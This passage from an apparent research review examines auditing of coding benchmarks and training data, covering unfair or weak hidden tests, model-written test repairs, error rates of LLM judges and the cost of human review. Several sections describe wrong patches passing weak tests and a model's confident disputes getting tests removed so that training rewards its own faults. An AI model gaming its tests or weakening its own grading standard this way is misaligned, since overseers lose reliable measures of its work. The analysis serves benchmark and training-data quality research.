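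Zhang and colleagues also put a random sample of 79 cleared tasks through the later steps anyway. They found two errors, one of which was upheld by only one model family. This suggests that the audit missed few unfair tests, though with a sample this small, the true share of cleared tasks with unfair tests could be as high as 9%.

### Can models repair the tests?

Rajan had a model write new tests to block the wrong patches found on SWE-bench Verified. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 61.9% failed on the gold patch. Some of these tests imported code from the wrong place, and one required the opposite of the documented behavior. Such tests are easy to discard because identifying them takes only one run on the gold patch.

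A second model then judged whether each remaining test would block the wrong patch. Of the 42 positive verdicts that could be checked by running the tests, 16 (38%) were wrong because the test passed on both the gold patch and the wrong patch. In an earlier run without the gold-patch check, the judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the tests, and newer models may do better. In later work, Rajan counted a repair only when the new test passed on the reference solution and failed on the wrong patch. The pipeline produced such a test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data. The earlier judge's mistakes did no harm there, because running the tests determined which repairs counted.

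A test that passes this check may still reject other correct patches. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Coding agents wrote tests for 619 tasks, and each suite was run on patches submitted by other agents, with an average of 45 that pass the official tests and 89 that fail them. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on only 9.2% of the tasks, where success meant that its suite reproduced the bug, accepted every passing patch and rejected every failing one. On average, its suites rejected 89% of the failing patches but accepted only 50% of the passing ones.

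The 9.2% reflects a strict standard, because one mistake among more than 130 patches is enough to fail a task. Lu and colleagues had also excluded tasks whose bugs all their test-writing agents could easily reproduce. The official tests, which can themselves be wrong, define which patches are right. In one task, the web server Caddy crashed when a setting listed several addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, which the agent's tests didn't check, and the agent's tests required an error for an empty setting. The issue mentions neither requirement.

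In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) planted faults themselves so that they didn't have to rely on official labels for patches. Agents wrote test suites from detailed specifications of 165 applications. The best agent was Claude Opus 5. Of its tests, 96% passed on the original program, but its suites caught only 55.5% of the planted faults. In one example, a command had to accept several file paths, but the faulty version ignored the second, which tests with a single path couldn't detect. Checking tests against a reference solution therefore removes broken ones but doesn't make the rest thorough.

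To avoid adding unfair tests, Zhang and colleagues kept a new test only if it passed on the original code, on the gold patch and on every passing patch that the audit had not found to be wrong. For one task from pydantic, a data-validation library, they built five tests from counterexamples. They discarded four because each rejected a patch that the two families disagreed about, and the remaining test caught one of the five wrong patches. Across all tasks, the new tests caught 264 of the 484 known false positives. The rule lets more wrong patches through to avoid rejecting correct ones, which is sensible when the tests will determine a reward.

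### When a model's mistakes become the standard

The simplest approach would be to change the label whenever a confident model disagrees with the tests. In the example with 1,000 failed attempts, this would correct 160 labels but turn 496 correct ones into errors, raising the number of wrong labels from 200 to 536. The model's measured calibration would still improve, because every failed attempt it had been confident in would now count as a success.

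Removing the flagged attempts would do less harm to the labels. Of the 344 failures left, 40 (12%) would contain correct code. But the training set would lose 496 of its 800 true failures. The model was confident and wrong in all 496, so those are the examples it most needs to learn from.

A model could change the standard in this way without intending to cheat. If it habitually forgets to handle empty files, it will be confident in patches with that fault and will dispute every test that catches it. If its objections get those tests removed, later training will reward the fault. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Dylan P., 2026) studied training on labels that a model produces by majority vote over its own answers. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels left the direction of training intact, but flipping the same share by a shared rule destroyed it. The study measured how well models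 solve problems, not how well they assess their work, but a model's habitual blind spot would act much like a shared rule because it produces the same kind of error on many tasks.

Self-assessment training also makes the model worse at finding faulty tests. Confident learning needs predictions from a model that hasn't learned from the labels being checked, so Northcutt and colleagues trained on part of a dataset and checked the rest. A model rewarded for predicting hidden test results learns the tests' faults as well. On the overly strict DVC task, it would do best to state a 9.5% chance of passing, even for a patch that is almost certainly correct. The patch would then fail as predicted, leaving no disagreement to reveal the unfair test. Crashes and flaky tests can still contradict a trained model's predictions, but repeated runs can find those errors anyway. Checking only tasks left out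 of training is a partial fix, because the model can carry over general rules, such as "vague issues usually fail."

A well-trained model can miss most of the wrong labels in a dataset. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) estimate that 10.5% of the labels in this collection of 400,000 scanned documents are wrong, but the leading model disagrees with only 1.2% of the labels in the test portion. If that portion has the same error rate as the rest, these disagreements could expose at most about a ninth of its wrong labels. Stronger models may miss even more. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did and the corrected labels less often.

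Hidden tests also violate the original method's assumption, made in "Confident Learning", that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true category. For code, this would mean that every task has the same false-positive and false-negative rates, which earlier sections showed to be unrealistic.

### Who should decide?

An auditor can use a model's objection as a reason to inspect the tests, provided the objection alone never changes a label. The first safeguard is to require evidence from execution. To show that a test is unfair, the auditor should have a working alternative fix that fails only because of the disputed detail. Before adding a test, the auditor should confirm that the gold patch passes it and the disputed patch fails it.

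Even results from running code need checking. Rajan found two faults in the audit's own programs that had produced no error message. One program had read the wrong patches from a file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 patches that the new tests were meant to block differed from the confirmed ones. The other had skipped the parts of a patch that didn't fit the code, then run the tests anyway. A gold patch can also be wrong, as with Flipt's "is not one of" operator, so agreement with it isn't conclusive.

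Running code can't settle whether a requirement is fair. A person, or a model other than the one in training, should decide that from the task description. Yao and colleagues' reviewing agent works this way because the gold patch includes choices that the task leaves open. Votes among models are weaker protection. In SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues had three models vote on whether an altered patch was equivalent to the gold patch. If a majority voted yes and a newly written test rejected the patch, another model loosened the test. Two mistaken votes could therefore weaken the test.

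Dan and colleagues avoided this risk by never changing a hidden test to match an instruction. They added any requirement missing from the instruction, and discarded the task if the test was at fault. This loses some tasks, but a model's disagreement with a test can't lower the standard for the tasks that remain.

Auditors also need to inspect some cases that nobody has flagged. In the example, the confident model leaves 344 failures unflagged, and 40 of them contain correct code. A random sample of 100 of these failures would include about 12 with correct code. Without the sample, the auditor would not know that the flags had missed a fifth of the errors.

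### What a large repair costs

For SWE-bench Pro V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 flagged tasks. For each claimed fault, they recorded whether it was real and cited the lines that supported their decision. The most serious claims got a second independent review and a third from the project team. Dan and colleagues report that the flags on 45 tasks were wrong, 26 of which had claimed that the instruction gave away the solution. After the review, 89 tasks were discarded, 68 were edited and 43 were left unchanged.

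The flags missed many faults. A final pass over the whole benchmark changed 340 tasks beyond those already repaired because of a flag. Most of these changes were to grading files, for instance to stop the grader from running every test in a repository, but 116 were to instructions. In total, the project repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks.

Training sets are much larger. If 27% of the 32,079 ready-built tasks in SWE-rebench V2 were flagged, as in SWE-bench Pro, reviewing the flagged ones at two hours each would take about 17,000 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work. The SWE-Gym audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model use, which excludes some of the GPT runs. At that price, auditing SWE-rebench V2 would cost at least $42,000, plus people's time to check samples.

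A simpler audit might be enough. The Claude family's first rating, made without running any code, matched the final SWE-Gym verdict on 91% of tasks, and the GPT family's matched on 95%. But the final verdicts were partly based on those ratings, so the agreement overstates the ratings' accuracy. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether training on tasks chosen by a single rating works as well.

Even an expensive repair can leave weak tests behind. The engineers who repaired SWE-bench Pro generally discarded tasks with weak tests instead of writing new tests, and the audit covered only agents' failures, so it could not reveal wrong patches that had passed. This may help explain why Rajan, who searched deliberately for such patches, still found them on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.
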